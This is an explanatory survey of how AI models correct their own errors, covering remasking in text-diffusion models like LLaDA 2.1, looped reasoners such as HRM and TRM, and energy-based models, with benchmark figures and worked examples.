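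LLaDA 2.1, a family of blank-based models from 2026, replaces suspect tokens directly. It writes in blocks of 32 tokens, which it can't reopen once they are finished. Within a block, it keeps predicting the positions it has already filled, and it overwrites a token when the model gives more than 50% probability to a different one. This is quick, but Yao shows several ways in which it goes wrong:

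- In the sentence "He felt very purple", the model gave "purple" a probability of about 0.00002, so it had in effect recognised the error. But "sad" had 12% and "happy" 11%. Neither reached 50%, and "purple" stayed.
- On a reading question whose answer was 857, the model had filled in the 8 but not yet the other digits. With so little to go on, it gave 6 a probability of 64% and overwrote the 8. The final answer was 657.
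- On another question, the answer was the name Jon Kitna. The model replaced "Jon" with "Kit", the beginning of the surname, and lost the first name.

Yao's alternative, token-to-mask refinement, remasks a doubtful token instead of replacing it. The version that worked best overall remasks a token whenever the model's probability for it falls below a set threshold. The model can now reject "purple" without first having a confident replacement. It can also put off choosing the first digit of 857 until the other two are in place; once they were, it gave the 8 a probability of 94%. To prevent endless changes, the method limits how often it can remask any one position and how many positions it can remask at once.

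A blank also does less harm to the surrounding text than a wrong word. Yao tested LLaDA 2.1 on the sentence "I went to France and visited the [blank] Tower", and it chose "Eiffel" with 97% probability. When "France" was also blank, the probability of "Eiffel" was still 82%. When "Japan" replaced "France", the model chose "Tokyo" with 91% probability. That answer is sensible, since there is a Tokyo Tower, but a plausible mistake is dangerous because the model draws sound conclusions from it.

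*Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026) compared these approaches on 1,319 school arithmetic problems, using the smaller LLaDA 2.1 model. The last column of the table gives the number of passes through the model per token, which is one for an ordinary left-to-right model.

| Correction method | Accuracy (%) | Passes per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 0.28 |
| LLaDA 2.1's direct replacement | 89.5 | 0.26 |
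| Random remasking, 2% chance per step | 87.1 | 0.43 |
| Random remasking, 10% chance per step | 89.8 | 1.35 |
| Random remasking, 10% chance, more repeats allowed | 91.3 | 2.88 |
| Remasking of low-probability tokens | 91.1 | 0.58 |

Random remasking can match targeted remasking, but it needs about five times as much computation. Targeted remasking needs about twice as much computation as direct replacement, and two to three times as much across Yao's 17 tests. The advantage of targeted remasking seems to come from combining better ways to spot and handle errors. When Yao kept LLaDA's own rule for spotting errors but remasked tokens instead of replacing them, accuracy was 89.8%. When Yao replaced the low-probability tokens instead of remasking them, accuracy was 89.4%.

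Even targeted remasking raises many false alarms. With a stricter threshold, the model changed the token in only 1.2% of the positions it reopened. With the usual settings, Yao's method solved 56 problems that direct replacement got wrong but missed 35 that direct replacement got right, a modest net gain of 21. On most of the 17 tests, the gain was less than two percentage points.

### Sound reasoning with a corrupted answer

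The case for letting a model revise its words would be strongest if many of its mistakes were errors in writing out the answer rather than failures of reasoning. Yao found that the smaller LLaDA 2.1 model, with direct replacement, got 194 of the 1,098 Chinese primary-school math problems in CMATH wrong. In 155 of these (79.9%), its reasoning had reached the correct answer but the final answer was corrupted. The model added digits (18 became 188), dropped them (32 became 2), changed a single digit, or repeated the marker that introduces the answer.

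Remasking repaired 92 of the 155 corrupted answers but barely changed the number of true reasoning errors, which went from 39 to 38. It also introduced 39 new errors, 30 of them corrupted answers, but overall accuracy still rose from 82.3% to 88.3%. On a programming test, remasking lowered the score from 64% to 61%. Yao suspects that it disturbed pieces of code that looked improbable on their own but were necessary to the program.

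The 79.9% figure seems to depend on the set-up. In *Remask, Don't Replace*, the same model scored 92.3% on the same test under a different set-up, before any remasking, and remasking added only 0.1 points. A score of 92.3% leaves about 85 errors of all kinds, so the model must have got at least 70 of the 155 corrupted answers right because of the new set-up alone. The programming result also reversed, with remasking raising the score from 76.8% to 80.5%. Text-diffusion models evidently can spoil a sound solution while writing out the answer, but how often they do so depends heavily on the set-up.

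### Training on the model's own errors

LLaDA 2.1's developers trained it to correct visible tokens by replacing some with random ones and having the model restore the originals. But random errors look very different from a model's own. When Yao replaced "France" with "banana" in the sentence about the tower, the model's probability for "Eiffel" fell to 33%, but no other name overtook it. Replacing "France" with "Japan" made the model confidently choose the wrong tower. Training on random errors gives a model little practice with errors that fit their surroundings. Wu and colleagues found the same gap between planted and natural errors in left-to-right models.

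*Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (Yao, 2026) replaces most of the random errors used in training with the model's own. The model first fills in some of the blanks in a passage, then has to correct its wrong guesses and leave the right ones alone. Only 5% of the filled positions get a random token. The extra training was brief and used 50,000 passages of English educational prose, with no Chinese mathematics.

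After the training, accuracy on CMATH rose from 82.3% to 87.8%, although the correction method stayed the same. The model made fewer corrections, 7.5 per problem instead of 11.9. Most of the improvement came from final answers that the model no longer spoiled. Before the training, it had correctly calculated that a bus travels 1,440 km but answered 4,440, and that a factory saves 1,170 tons of coal but answered 11,770. On a trivia question about dog breeds, it had written 7,819 tokens and made 59 replacements without reaching a usable answer, whereas after the training it wrote "labrador".

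The model solved 9 of 30 problems from a hard mathematics competition both before and after the training. This is what one would expect if the training prevents slips but doesn't improve reasoning. The experiment can't show that using the model's own errors caused the gain, because Yao didn't train a second model on the same passages with random errors. Some of the gain may come from the additional training itself. A different set-up raised the same starting score of 82.3% to 92.3% without any training.

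A model can also learn to spot errors through a separate component. Meshchaninov and colleagues had a blank-based model fill in a partly hidden text, marked every token that differed from the original, and trained a small added layer to predict those marks. The layer then chooses which tokens to turn back into blanks. It receives the completed draft without any indication of which tokens were visible from the start. Those tokens were always correct in training, so the layer would have learned to predict that they were correct just because they had been visible. The marks are imperfect, since a word can differ from the original and still be a good choice.

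Kornhardt, Chemseddine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning*, build both parts into one model. It trains on drafts that contain its own mistakes, and for each position $i$ it predicts a token and also a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1. At every step, the chance of writing token $v$ there is

$$c_i \, p_i(v),$$

and the chance of leaving the position blank, or making it blank again, is $1 - c_i$. The model also estimates what share of its work is correct so far and stops when that estimate is close to 100%.

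On 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, this system solved 95.2%. A standard blank-based model of the same basic design solved 31.6%, and adding ReMDM's random remasking raised that to 51.3%. Filling in the highest-confidence cells first, with no remasking, solved 68.8%, so some of the standard model's failures came from filling in difficult cells too early. The 95.2% comes from combining ten runs, though Kornhardt and colleagues report that this helped only slightly. They trained on about three million puzzles, so their result isn't comparable with scores from models trained on only 1,000. The method is meant for problems with a single correct solution, where any departure from it is an error.

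DiffusionGemma's first stage of training likewise used random errors. In the second stage, Google DeepMind trained the model on its own attempts to refine canvases, mainly to make it faster and raise its scores. This may also have taught it something about its own mistakes.

Such training has limits, because token-by-token repair suits a wrong digit much better than a wrong plan. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* reports that training on visible errors makes a model's confidence drop sharply at the wrong tokens, as remasking requires, but remasking still didn't repair the model's own wrong solutions. These differed from the reference solution by a median of 59 tokens, and by 109 on one programming test. The method also keeps the text's length fixed, so it can't insert a missing line or delete an extra one.

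### Using diffusion to repair another model's draft

For larger errors, a diffusion model can take the failed solution as input and write a new one. In *DCGC*, Oh, Lee and Lee (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter LLaDA model to do this. A left-to-right model, Llama 3.1 8B, first attempts a problem. The diffusion model then receives the problem and the attempt, starts from blanks, and writes its own solution.

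A wrong draft can mislead the model as well as help it. At each step, DCGC therefore makes one set of predictions from the problem alone and another from the problem together with the draft. It gives the draft extra weight at a position only when the draft makes the model more confident there. If $C_{\text{both}}$ and $C_{\text{problem}}$ are the highest probabilities at that position with and without the draft, the extra weight is

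$$\max(0,\; C_{\text{both}} - C_{\text{problem}}).$$

Oh and colleagues collected problems that Llama had got wrong on six tests. DCGC solved 24.8% of them on average. Llama, after training on the same data, solved 16.3% when it criticised and rewrote its answers. A version of the diffusion model that worked from the problem alone, without the draft, solved 22.4%. Most of the recovered answers therefore came from giving the problem to a second model, and the draft added only about 2.4 percentage points.

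The gains shrink when nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. Oh and colleagues had Llama answer each problem five times, and used DCGC only when no answer appeared at least three times. Accuracy rose from 41.2% to 43.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 86.8% to 87.0% on school arithmetic. Some of the drafts sent for correction were already right. DCGC's new solution was right on only 53% of 45 such arithmetic problems and 45% of 65 such competition problems.

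How much of this is correction is open to question, because a solution that keeps hardly any of the draft is closer to a second attempt than to a repair. On the competition problems Llama had failed, about two thirds of DCGC's solutions reused little of the draft's wording, and on school arithmetic about a quarter did. The draft still influenced the result, since accuracy on the competition problems fell from 22.3% to 10.3% when Oh and colleagues substituted a draft from an unrelated problem.

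## The view that correction belongs in the hidden state: looped models

In a text-diffusion model, a wrong token affects the predictions around it for as long as it remains in the text. Builders of looped models want to keep intermediate work out of the text, so a looped model refines its hidden state and chooses tokens only at the end. The numbers in that state can change gradually and represent several possible answers at once, so the model doesn't have to choose a digit for one Sudoku cell before working on the rest of the grid.

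The other argument for looping is that it adds depth without adding weights. Hard problems often take many steps, each of which depends on the one before. An ordinary network has a fixed number of layers, and adding a layer means adding weights, while a looped model runs the same layers again. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that, on synthetic problems such as addition, $k$ layers run $L$ times did nearly as well as a network with $kL$ separate layers. On such tasks, two layers run 20 times would nearly match a 40-layer network with 20 times as many weights in its layers.

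In symbols, each step of the loop is

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t, x),$$

where $x$ is the problem, $z_t$ is the hidden state after $t$ steps, and $f$ is the network, whose weights are the same at every step. The network reads the problem again each time and produces the next state, $z_{t+1}$. After the last step, an output layer turns the state into an answer.

Reusing layers can also help a model solve problems it hasn't seen. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, trained a network with 42 separate blocks of layers on Sudoku-Extreme. It solved 93.8% of the training puzzles but only 2.6% of the test puzzles, so it had evidently memorised the training puzzles. A network of two blocks, run 21 times, did the same amount of computation with about a twentieth of the weights. It solved 94.5% of the training puzzles and 32.6% of the test puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that looping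 helps because small networks memorise less, but offers no theory to support this.

### Two states, trained in segments

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, has 27 million parameters and two networks, each with its own hidden state. The fast network updates its state $z_L$ several times, and then the slow network updates its state $z_H$ once:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L).$$

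Wang and colleagues took the idea of combining slow and fast updates from brain regions that work at different speeds. Their practical concern was that a simple loop tends to settle quickly, after which more steps achieve nothing. Each slow update changes the conditions for the fast network, which then has to start settling again.

They trained the model in segments:

1. The model runs a few cycles and reads an answer out of its slow state.
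2. The training program compares this with the correct answer. The size of the error, called the loss, determines how it adjusts the weights.
3. The model keeps its state and begins the next segment from there, for up to 16 segments per puzzle.

This gives the model practice at correcting its own mistakes. Each new segment starts from a state the model produced, including any mistakes, and the loss rewards reaching the right answer from there. By contrast, Wu and colleagues trained left-to-right models on planted errors, and those models missed most of the errors they made themselves.

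The model also learns when to halt. After each segment, a small added layer scores two options, stopping and continuing. Stopping is worth 1 if the current answer is right and 0 if wrong, and continuing is worth the best score the layer predicts for later. When stopping scores higher, training moves on to another puzzle. On Sudoku-Extreme, training used fewer than two segments per puzzle on average.

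Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, replaces the two networks with a single network of two layers. It keeps a current answer $y$ and a scratchpad $z$, and updates them by

$$z \leftarrow f(x + y + z) \quad \text{(six times)}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y + z) \quad \text{(once)}.$$

A segment consists of three such rounds, or 21 passes through the two layers. Over 16 segments, the model does as much computation as a network 672 layers deep.

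The most important change was in how far training traces an error back through the model's updates. HRM's training traced it through only the last update of each state. That shortcut is mathematically sound if the states have reached a fixed point, but Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that they probably hadn't. TRM's training traces the error through all seven updates of the last round. TRM solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles with this method, compared with 56.5% when it used the shortcut and 55.0% for HRM.

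Keeping the answer separate from a single scratchpad also worked better than merging them into one state, which scored 71.9%, or splitting the scratchpad into six parts, which scored 77.6%. TRM's halting rule is also simpler. The model estimates the probability that its current answer is right, and training moves on when this exceeds one half. In testing, the model doesn't use the estimate and always runs all 16 segments.

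The best design depends on the puzzle. The version that solved 87.4% of the Sudokus combines information from different cells using fixed weights, which suits a small grid of constant size. It solved none of the mazes in Maze-Hard, a test with 30-by-30 grids. A version that uses attention, which weights each cell according to the grid's contents, solved 85.3% of the mazes but only 74.7% of the Sudokus.

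### Which parts of HRM matter

HRM attracted notice partly because it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, more than some much larger language models at the time. The benchmark consists of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from two or three examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, then tested which parts of the model were responsible for the score. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau's account of that analysis, training with a loss after each of several segments raised accuracy from 19% to 39%. The two-speed structure added little, since an ordinary network that made a single pass in each segment scored 35.7%, compared with 39.0% for HRM.

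*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) notes that follow-up analyses also credit data augmentation, which means making altered copies of each puzzle, for example by rotating or recolouring it. HRM solved 1,000 such versions of each ARC puzzle and submitted the two most common answers, so some of its ARC score came from voting. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that TRM, which also votes, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and won first place among the papers in the foundation's annual competition.

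Huang and colleagues found much the same on Sudoku. Their two-block loop solved 32.6% of the test puzzles, and they then added features one at a time. Training in segments, with 16 times as many steps, raised the score to 74.7%. Using two speeds raised it to 76.5%, and learned halting during training raised it to 84.8%. Halting lowered accuracy on the training puzzles from 99.3% to 82.2%, because the model spent less time on puzzles it had already solved and memorised them less.

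### Why noise helps a stuck loop

HRM and TRM normally start from the same initial state and use no randomness, so they follow the same path every time they run on a given puzzle. If that path leads to a fixed point $z^*$, where $f(z^*, x) = z^*$, more steps don't change the state. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) found that HRM tends to stay at the first fixed point it reaches, even when the answer there is wrong.

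A loop with a single number for its state works in the same way. Suppose that

$$f(z) = 1.5z - 0.5z^3,$$

that $z = 1$ stands for the right answer, and that $z = -1$ stands for a wrong one. Both are fixed points. Starting from −0.1, the loop moves to −0.15, −0.22 and −0.33, and it is almost at −1 by the eighth step. If a random push of 0.2 moves the start to +0.1, the loop goes to 1 instead. The same push has no lasting effect once the loop has reached −1. It moves the state to −0.8, and the next step takes it back to −0.94.

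In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) applied this idea to TRM without retraining it. They had observed that in some runs the model reached the right answer within a few segments. In others, it stayed near a wrong answer for many segments before suddenly moving to the right one, and in failed runs it stayed near a wrong answer until the end. They therefore added random numbers to the hidden state before every segment and ran the model many times in parallel.

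On one puzzle that TRM had failed, 8 of 100 noisy runs escaped and reached the right answer. If each run has an 8% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of $K$ runs does so is

$$1 - 0.92^K,$$

or 34% for 5 runs, 88% for 25 and nearly 100% for 100. In the experiment, none of the runs escaped with $K = 5$, and one did with $K = 25$.

To choose among the answers from different runs, Sghaier and colleagues used TRM's learned halting estimate and kept the run with the highest value. On Sudoku-Extreme, 100 runs of 64 segments each raised accuracy from 87.3% to 98.75%. At least one run was right on 99.06% of the puzzles, so this method rarely missed a right answer when there was one. It did worse on Maze-Hard, where at least one run was right on 95.7% of the mazes, but the run with the highest estimate was right on only 84.5%. Choosing the most common answer did slightly better, at 87%.

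Parallel runs were a better use of computation than a single long run. On a mixed set of pencil puzzles, running TRM for 100 times as many segments raised its accuracy from 81.2% to 83.4%, while 100 noisy runs of normal length reached 94.6%. With 25 runs, accuracy was 91.8% with noise at every segment, 89.6% with noise only at the start, and 85.6% with noise only in the second half. Noise can therefore free some stuck runs, but it seems to help more by sending runs down different paths before they get stuck.

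This makes much of the gain look like resampling. Running a model 100 times and keeping the best answer is close to what developers do with language models, as Sghaier and colleagues note. One difference is that the randomness has to be added to the hidden state. When they instead sampled answers from the model's final predictions, they found almost no new correct ones.

### Successors from 2026

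Huang and colleagues also used noise, but they added it during training so that the model would learn to reach the right answer from many different states. Their Equilibrium Reasoner starts each run from a random state and updates it by

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + (1-\lambda)\bigl(f(z_t, x) - z_t\bigr) + \beta\,\varepsilon_t.$$

The term in large brackets is the change an ordinary loop would make. The model makes 95% of that change ($\lambda = 0.05$) and adds random numbers $\varepsilon_t$ multiplied by $\beta = 0.01$.

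At the usual 16 segments, this raised accuracy only from 84.8% to 86.4% on Sudoku, but from 44.9% to 82.2% on mazes with a single correct route. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) explains that single-route mazes make a cleaner test because mazes in Maze-Hard can have several shortest paths, while the answer key contains only one. This ambiguity can keep a model from settling on a single stable answer.

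The Equilibrium Reasoner also improves with extra computation. It solved 93.0% of Sudoku-Extreme with one run of 64 segments and 99.8% with 128 such runs, from which Huang and colleagues chose the one whose state was changing least at the end. They warn that this rule is unreliable for ordinary TRM, which can settle on a wrong answer.

Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) returned to one network and one state in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*. They think HRM's two-speed structure helped mainly by giving information a shortcut through the many steps, where signals otherwise tend to degrade. They therefore rescaled the numbers passed between layers and between steps to keep the state from growing without limit or losing information. Their model, which uses attention, solved 94.2% of Sudoku-Extreme. The closest comparison is the TRM version with attention, which scored 74.7%.

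The Fixed-Point Reasoner has no separate halting layer. It stops when the state has almost stopped changing, which Movahedi and colleagues measure by

$$r_t = \frac{\lVert z_t - f(z_t, x) \rVert}{\lVert f(z_t, x) \rVert}.$$

The double bars denote the largest number in the list, ignoring minus signs. The model stops when $r_t$ falls below a threshold, which was 0.1 in their halting comparisons. Some loops circle a fixed point without reaching it, so the program shortens the steps when $r_t$ stops improving:

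$$z_{t+1} = \eta\, f(z_t, x) + (1-\eta)\, z_t,$$

with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. At a fixed point, $f(z_t, x)$ equals $z_t$, so the formula gives back $z_t$ whatever the value of $\eta$. Shorter steps can therefore calm the loop without changing where its fixed points are.

Movahedi and colleagues compared this rule with TRM's learned halting on a task in which the model follows a series of rearrangements of five objects and gives the final order. They trained the models on series of 32 rearrangements and tested them on 128. TRM did poorly until they added a component suited to the task. It then scored 91.4% with a fixed number of steps, but 65.3% with its learned halting. The Fixed-Point Reasoner scored 98.1% and used more steps on longer series. Learned halting can evidently cause a model to stop at the wrong time on problems longer than those it was trained on.

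Looped Flows, a method from September 2026, treats each pass of the loop as a step that removes noise, much as a diffusion model does. Chen and colleagues list its Sudoku-Extreme score as 97.9% with one run and 99.3% with five.

| Model | Main change | Single run (%) | Several runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Two networks at different speeds, trained in segments | 55.0 | – |
| TRM | One small network, error traced through a full round | 87.4 | – |
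| Probabilistic TRM | Noise added to a trained TRM | 87.3 (without noise) | 98.75 (100 runs) |
| Equilibrium Reasoner | Random starts and noise during training | 93.0 | 99.8 (128 runs) |
| Fixed-Point Reasoner | One state, stops when it settles | 94.2 | – |
| Looped Flows | Passes of the loop remove noise | 97.9 | 99.3 (5 runs) |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the models ran for different numbers of steps. Some scores are also hard to reproduce. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) reports 91.4% for another looped design, the Attractor Model, but Movahedi and colleagues got only 71.4% when they tried to reproduce it.

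### Language models with recurrent depth

Some language models also use recurrent depth, which means they run some of their layers several times before writing each token. Geiping and colleagues built such a model in 2025, and Huang and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that running shared layers more times than in training can improve results.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a family of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that make four passes through their layers and perform comparably to larger models. Zhu and colleagues argue that ordinary language models make too little use of pretraining because they learn to reason mainly by writing text, in the later stages of training.

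Recurrent depth gives a language model much less room for correction than TRM has. TRM can change any cell of a Sudoku until the end, but a looped language model that writes from left to right can change its hidden state only before it picks the next token. After that, it can't change the token, just like any other left-to-right model.

Ouro's performance also doesn't show that the extra passes correct errors. If looped layers work nearly as well as separate ones, as Saunshi and colleagues found on synthetic tasks, a small looped model should perform like a larger ordinary one. An ordinary network's prediction also improves from layer to layer, and researchers don't usually call this self-correction.

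Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad found that training can make the loop less necessary. In their Attractor Model, the first layers propose an initial state, and a loop refines it until it settles at a fixed point. In their language model, this took about eight passes or fewer. During training, the first layers learned to propose states already close to the fixed point.

### Do the extra steps repair errors or finish the computation?

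In the rearrangement test, the extra steps mostly finish the computation. A longer series takes more work, and a model that stops early is more likely to have an incomplete answer than one it needs to revise. Sudoku is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues read out HRM's predicted grid at each step and saw it fill in digits, run into conflicts and then change digits, much like a solver that guesses and backtracks.

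These grids are weaker evidence than they appear. The output layer gives a digit for every cell at every step, even when the model has hardly begun, so a wrong digit may be only a placeholder. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) objects more generally that reading out intermediate states shows what information they contain but not how the model uses it.

Long runs provide better evidence. On a smaller Sudoku test, Huang and colleagues' model solved 84.3% of the puzzles with 16 segments and 96.1% with 1,024. So on roughly one puzzle in eight, the model would have answered wrongly after 16 segments but correctly later. The gain doesn't show whether the model had settled on the wrong answer or was only partway to the right one.

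The delayed successes that Sghaier and colleagues observed are the most convincing cases of repair, because the model replaced a persistent wrong answer and had an error signal while that answer was in place. It stayed near the wrong answer for several segments, with no steady rise in the number of correct cells, and then jumped to the right one. Its halting estimate was low while it was stuck and rose at the jump.

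But the model doesn't use this signal to choose its next step. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier looped models use self-assessment only to decide when to stop or which run to keep. In the failed runs, TRM's halting estimate stayed low to the end, while the loop kept returning to the same wrong answer.

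## The view that a model should score whole answers and improve the score: energy-based models

Supporters of energy-based models want the signal used to detect an error to also guide its repair. They use one learned score, called the energy, for both. The energy is a score for the whole answer and should be lower for better answers.

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote a 2006 tutorial on energy-based learning, believes that "true reasoning should be formulated as an optimization problem", that is, as a search for the answer with the best score. He said this in the Logical Intelligence announcement that introduced the company's energy-based model, Kona 1.0, and named him chair of its technical research board.

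Yilun Du of Harvard University has helped develop most of the research models of this kind. Dai and Du (2026) argue in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that an energy function separates what a model has learned about good answers from the procedure it uses to find one. The same energy function can rank finished answers, guide a search through partial ones, or refine a single candidate.

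Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) argues mostly for scoring unfinished reasoning, which it compares to planning. A planner who learns only at the end that a plan has failed must guess again, while a score for the half-finished plan could show which part is broken. The company thinks language models lack such a score because they are trained to predict the next token, not to make the whole chain of reasoning sound.

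### Descent on two cells

For a problem $x$ and a candidate answer $y$, the energy is a number $E(x, y)$. Its gradient, $\nabla_y E$, has one entry for each number in the candidate, which gives how fast the energy would rise if that number increased. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient therefore lowers the energy:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t - \lambda\, \nabla_y E(x, y_t),$$

where $\lambda$ is the step size. This is gradient descent, the procedure that developers use to train neural networks. In training it adjusts the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the answer changes.

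The method needs an answer made of numbers that can change gradually, so a model has to represent a digit by something like a probability. Suppose that two cells in a Sudoku row must hold different digits, and only 1 and 2 are left. Let $a$ and $b$ be the chances that each cell holds 1, and read a cell as 1 if its chance is above one half and as 2 if it is below. In a valid answer, one chance is 1 and the other is 0, so they add up to 1. A simple energy that expresses this is

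$$E = (a + b - 1)^2.$$

Both entries of the gradient are $2(a + b - 1)$. With a step size of 0.25, each step subtracts half of $a + b - 1$ from both $a$ and $b$.

If $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.6$, both cells read as 1, which breaks the rule, and the energy is 0.25. One step subtracts 0.25 from each number and gives 0.65 and 0.35. The energy is now zero and the cells read as 1 and 2. The digit changed only in the less certain cell.

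If both numbers start at 0.9, one step takes them both to 0.5. The energy and its gradient are zero again, so further steps change nothing, but neither cell has a digit. Descent has minimized the energy correctly. The fault is in the energy, which is zero for any two numbers that add up to 1.

A better energy is the chance that the two cells hold the same digit, if each is drawn separately:

$$E = ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

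This energy is zero only for the two valid answers. When both cells are at 0.5, it is 0.5. The gradient there is still zero, so descent can still stall, but the high energy now shows that the answer is invalid. A slight random push is also enough to restart descent. From 0.51 and 0.49, the cells move apart and reach 1 and 0 in ten steps, if the program keeps each number between 0 and 1.

An energy-based model can fail because it assigns low energy to a wrong answer, or because descent stalls where the energy is still high. Training the energy function better can address the first problem, and adding noise or starting from several points can help with the second.

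### Comparing answers and combining rules

An energy isn't a probability, but a standard formula converts one into the other:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $e^{-E}$ over every possible answer. This sum is usually far too large to compute. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, describes left-to-right and energy-based models as having different payment plans for the same debt. A left-to-right model that fills in a Sudoku grid makes 81 choices among nine digits, so its sums contain 729 terms in all. A sum over whole grids would have $9^{81}$ terms, or about $2 \times 10^{77}$.

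Descent doesn't require this sum, because the sum is the same for every answer to a given problem. It cancels when a system compares two answers, and it has no effect on the gradient. Finding a good answer still takes a lot of computation, because the system has to take many steps. Dai and Du accept much more computation during inference, when a trained model produces an answer, in exchange for an energy that is easier to write down.

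They also point out that an ordinary language model already defines an energy, since the negative logarithm of a text's probability scores the whole text. The dispute is therefore largely about how a system uses its score. A left-to-right model that samples one token at a time does not go back and revise the text to improve its score.

Developers can also add energies together to combine learned rules with new ones without retraining. If one energy is low only when a robot's path is physically plausible and another only when it avoids obstacles, their sum is low only when both hold. In the two-cell example, a clue that the first cell holds 2 adds the term $a$, leaving $a = 0$, $b = 1$ as the only answer with zero energy. Dai and Du caution that the result depends on how accurate each energy is and how large it is relative to the others. If the clue's term were $0.01a$, an answer that ignored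 the clue would have an energy of only 0.01.

### Early models: IREM and IRED

Du's first model of this kind for reasoning was IREM. *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested it on problems such as adding numbers and finding shortest paths. IREM starts from random numbers and adjusts them to lower the energy until the energy stops changing, which gives it a natural stopping point. To train it, the researchers ran a fixed number of these steps, measured how far the result was from the right answer, and adjusted the energy function to reduce the difference. They also saved earlier results and sometimes resumed from them, because otherwise the answers could get worse when the model ran for more steps than it had in training.

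They argued that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In 3-SAT, the puzzle about true-or-false values, an energy can count the conditions that an answer breaks, which is quick even when there are many conditions. Under a standard assumption in computer science, a network that produced the right values in a single pass would need computation that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle.

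This is a good reason to learn an energy, but it doesn't make the lowest point easy to find, and the hard part of the problem moves from the network to the search. Du acknowledged this two years later in a paper that describes 3-SAT energies as flat almost everywhere, with steep drops at the solutions. Where the energy is flat, the gradient gives no direction. The checker for the proof language Lean is an extreme case. Miranda describes it as a hand-built energy that is zero for a valid proof and infinite for an invalid one. It works very well for checking finished proofs but has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

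IREM had smaller errors than four other types of network on nearly every test, but its advantage on harder problems varied widely. On addition problems harder than those it was trained on, its error was 0.0021, compared with 0.1577 for the next best network. On matrix inversion, its error rose from 0.0108 on familiar problems to 0.2083 on harder ones, only slightly below the next best network's 0.2123.

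*Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (Du, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2024) addresses two weaknesses of the earlier approach. Training through a long series of descent steps was slow and unstable, and descent could get stuck in one of the many low points of a complicated energy. The paper's model, IRED, learns ten energies for the same problem, from very smooth to very sharp. It descends on the smoothest first, where there are few places to get stuck, and starts each later descent from the previous result.

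IRED doesn't need to run the whole descent during training. The program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a correct answer and trains the gradient at that point to match the noise, so that a step against the gradient removes it. This is how diffusion models learn, and it gives the energy the right slope near the correct answer. But it doesn't guarantee that the correct answer has the lowest energy of all, so the researchers added a second loss. It compares the energy of the correct answer, $E^+$, with that of a deliberately corrupted one, $E^-$:

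$$L = -\log \frac{e^{-E^+}}{e^{-E^+} + e^{-E^-}}.$$

The second loss is 0.69 if the two energies are equal and falls to 0.13 if the correct answer's energy is lower by 2. It therefore directly penalises assigning a lower energy to a wrong answer.

Du and colleagues report that IRED outperformed earlier energy-based, diffusion and looped models, especially on problems harder than those it was trained on, including Sudokus. They attribute its advantage over ordinary diffusion to the extra descent steps it takes on each energy function, which can remove small errors before they build up.

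### Energy-Based Transformers

IREM and IRED were specialised problem solvers. In 2025, Alexi Gladstone and colleagues proposed Energy-Based Transformers, which apply the idea to general pretraining. Transformers are the networks behind nearly all current language models. Their summary on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, describes the energy as a learned verifier. The model starts with a guess and lowers its energy step by step, so it can take more steps on a difficult prediction. Gladstone and colleagues say the model learns this from pretraining data alone and improves faster than comparable transformers as developers add data and computing power.

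One version predicts text from left to right, as GPT does. Like a looped language model, it can revise a token only before writing it. Whether an energy-based model can rewrite its work therefore depends on what its energy covers. Miranda wants to convert existing language models into energy-based ones that score whole texts, since billions of dollars have already been spent on training them. His research group was only starting this work in June 2026.

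### How an Energy-Based Reasoner works

The most successful model in this line so far is the Energy-Based Reasoner (November 2026) by Chen and colleagues, including Du and Gladstone. Unlike the earlier models, it applies descent to a hidden state rather than to the answer itself. For Sudoku, the state holds 256 numbers for each cell. A small network takes the state and the puzzle as input, computes one number per cell, and adds these up to get the energy. The network uses attention, so each cell's number depends on the rest of the grid.

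The model solves a puzzle as follows:

1. It fills the hidden state with random numbers.
2. It adds a little noise to the state and computes the energy and its gradient.
3. It moves the state one step against the gradient and rescales it, so that the numbers can't grow without limit.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, in segments of 21 steps each, until the gradient is close to zero or it has completed 64 segments.
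5. An output layer reads a digit for each cell from the final state.

In symbols, each step is

$$z_{t+1} = \Pi\bigl(\tilde z_t - \alpha\, \nabla E(\tilde z_t, x)\bigr),$$

where $\tilde z_t$ is the state with noise added, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the rescaling. On Sudoku, the noise shrinks as the run continues, so the model explores at first and settles later. Developers can also run it from several random starts and keep the answer with the lowest energy.

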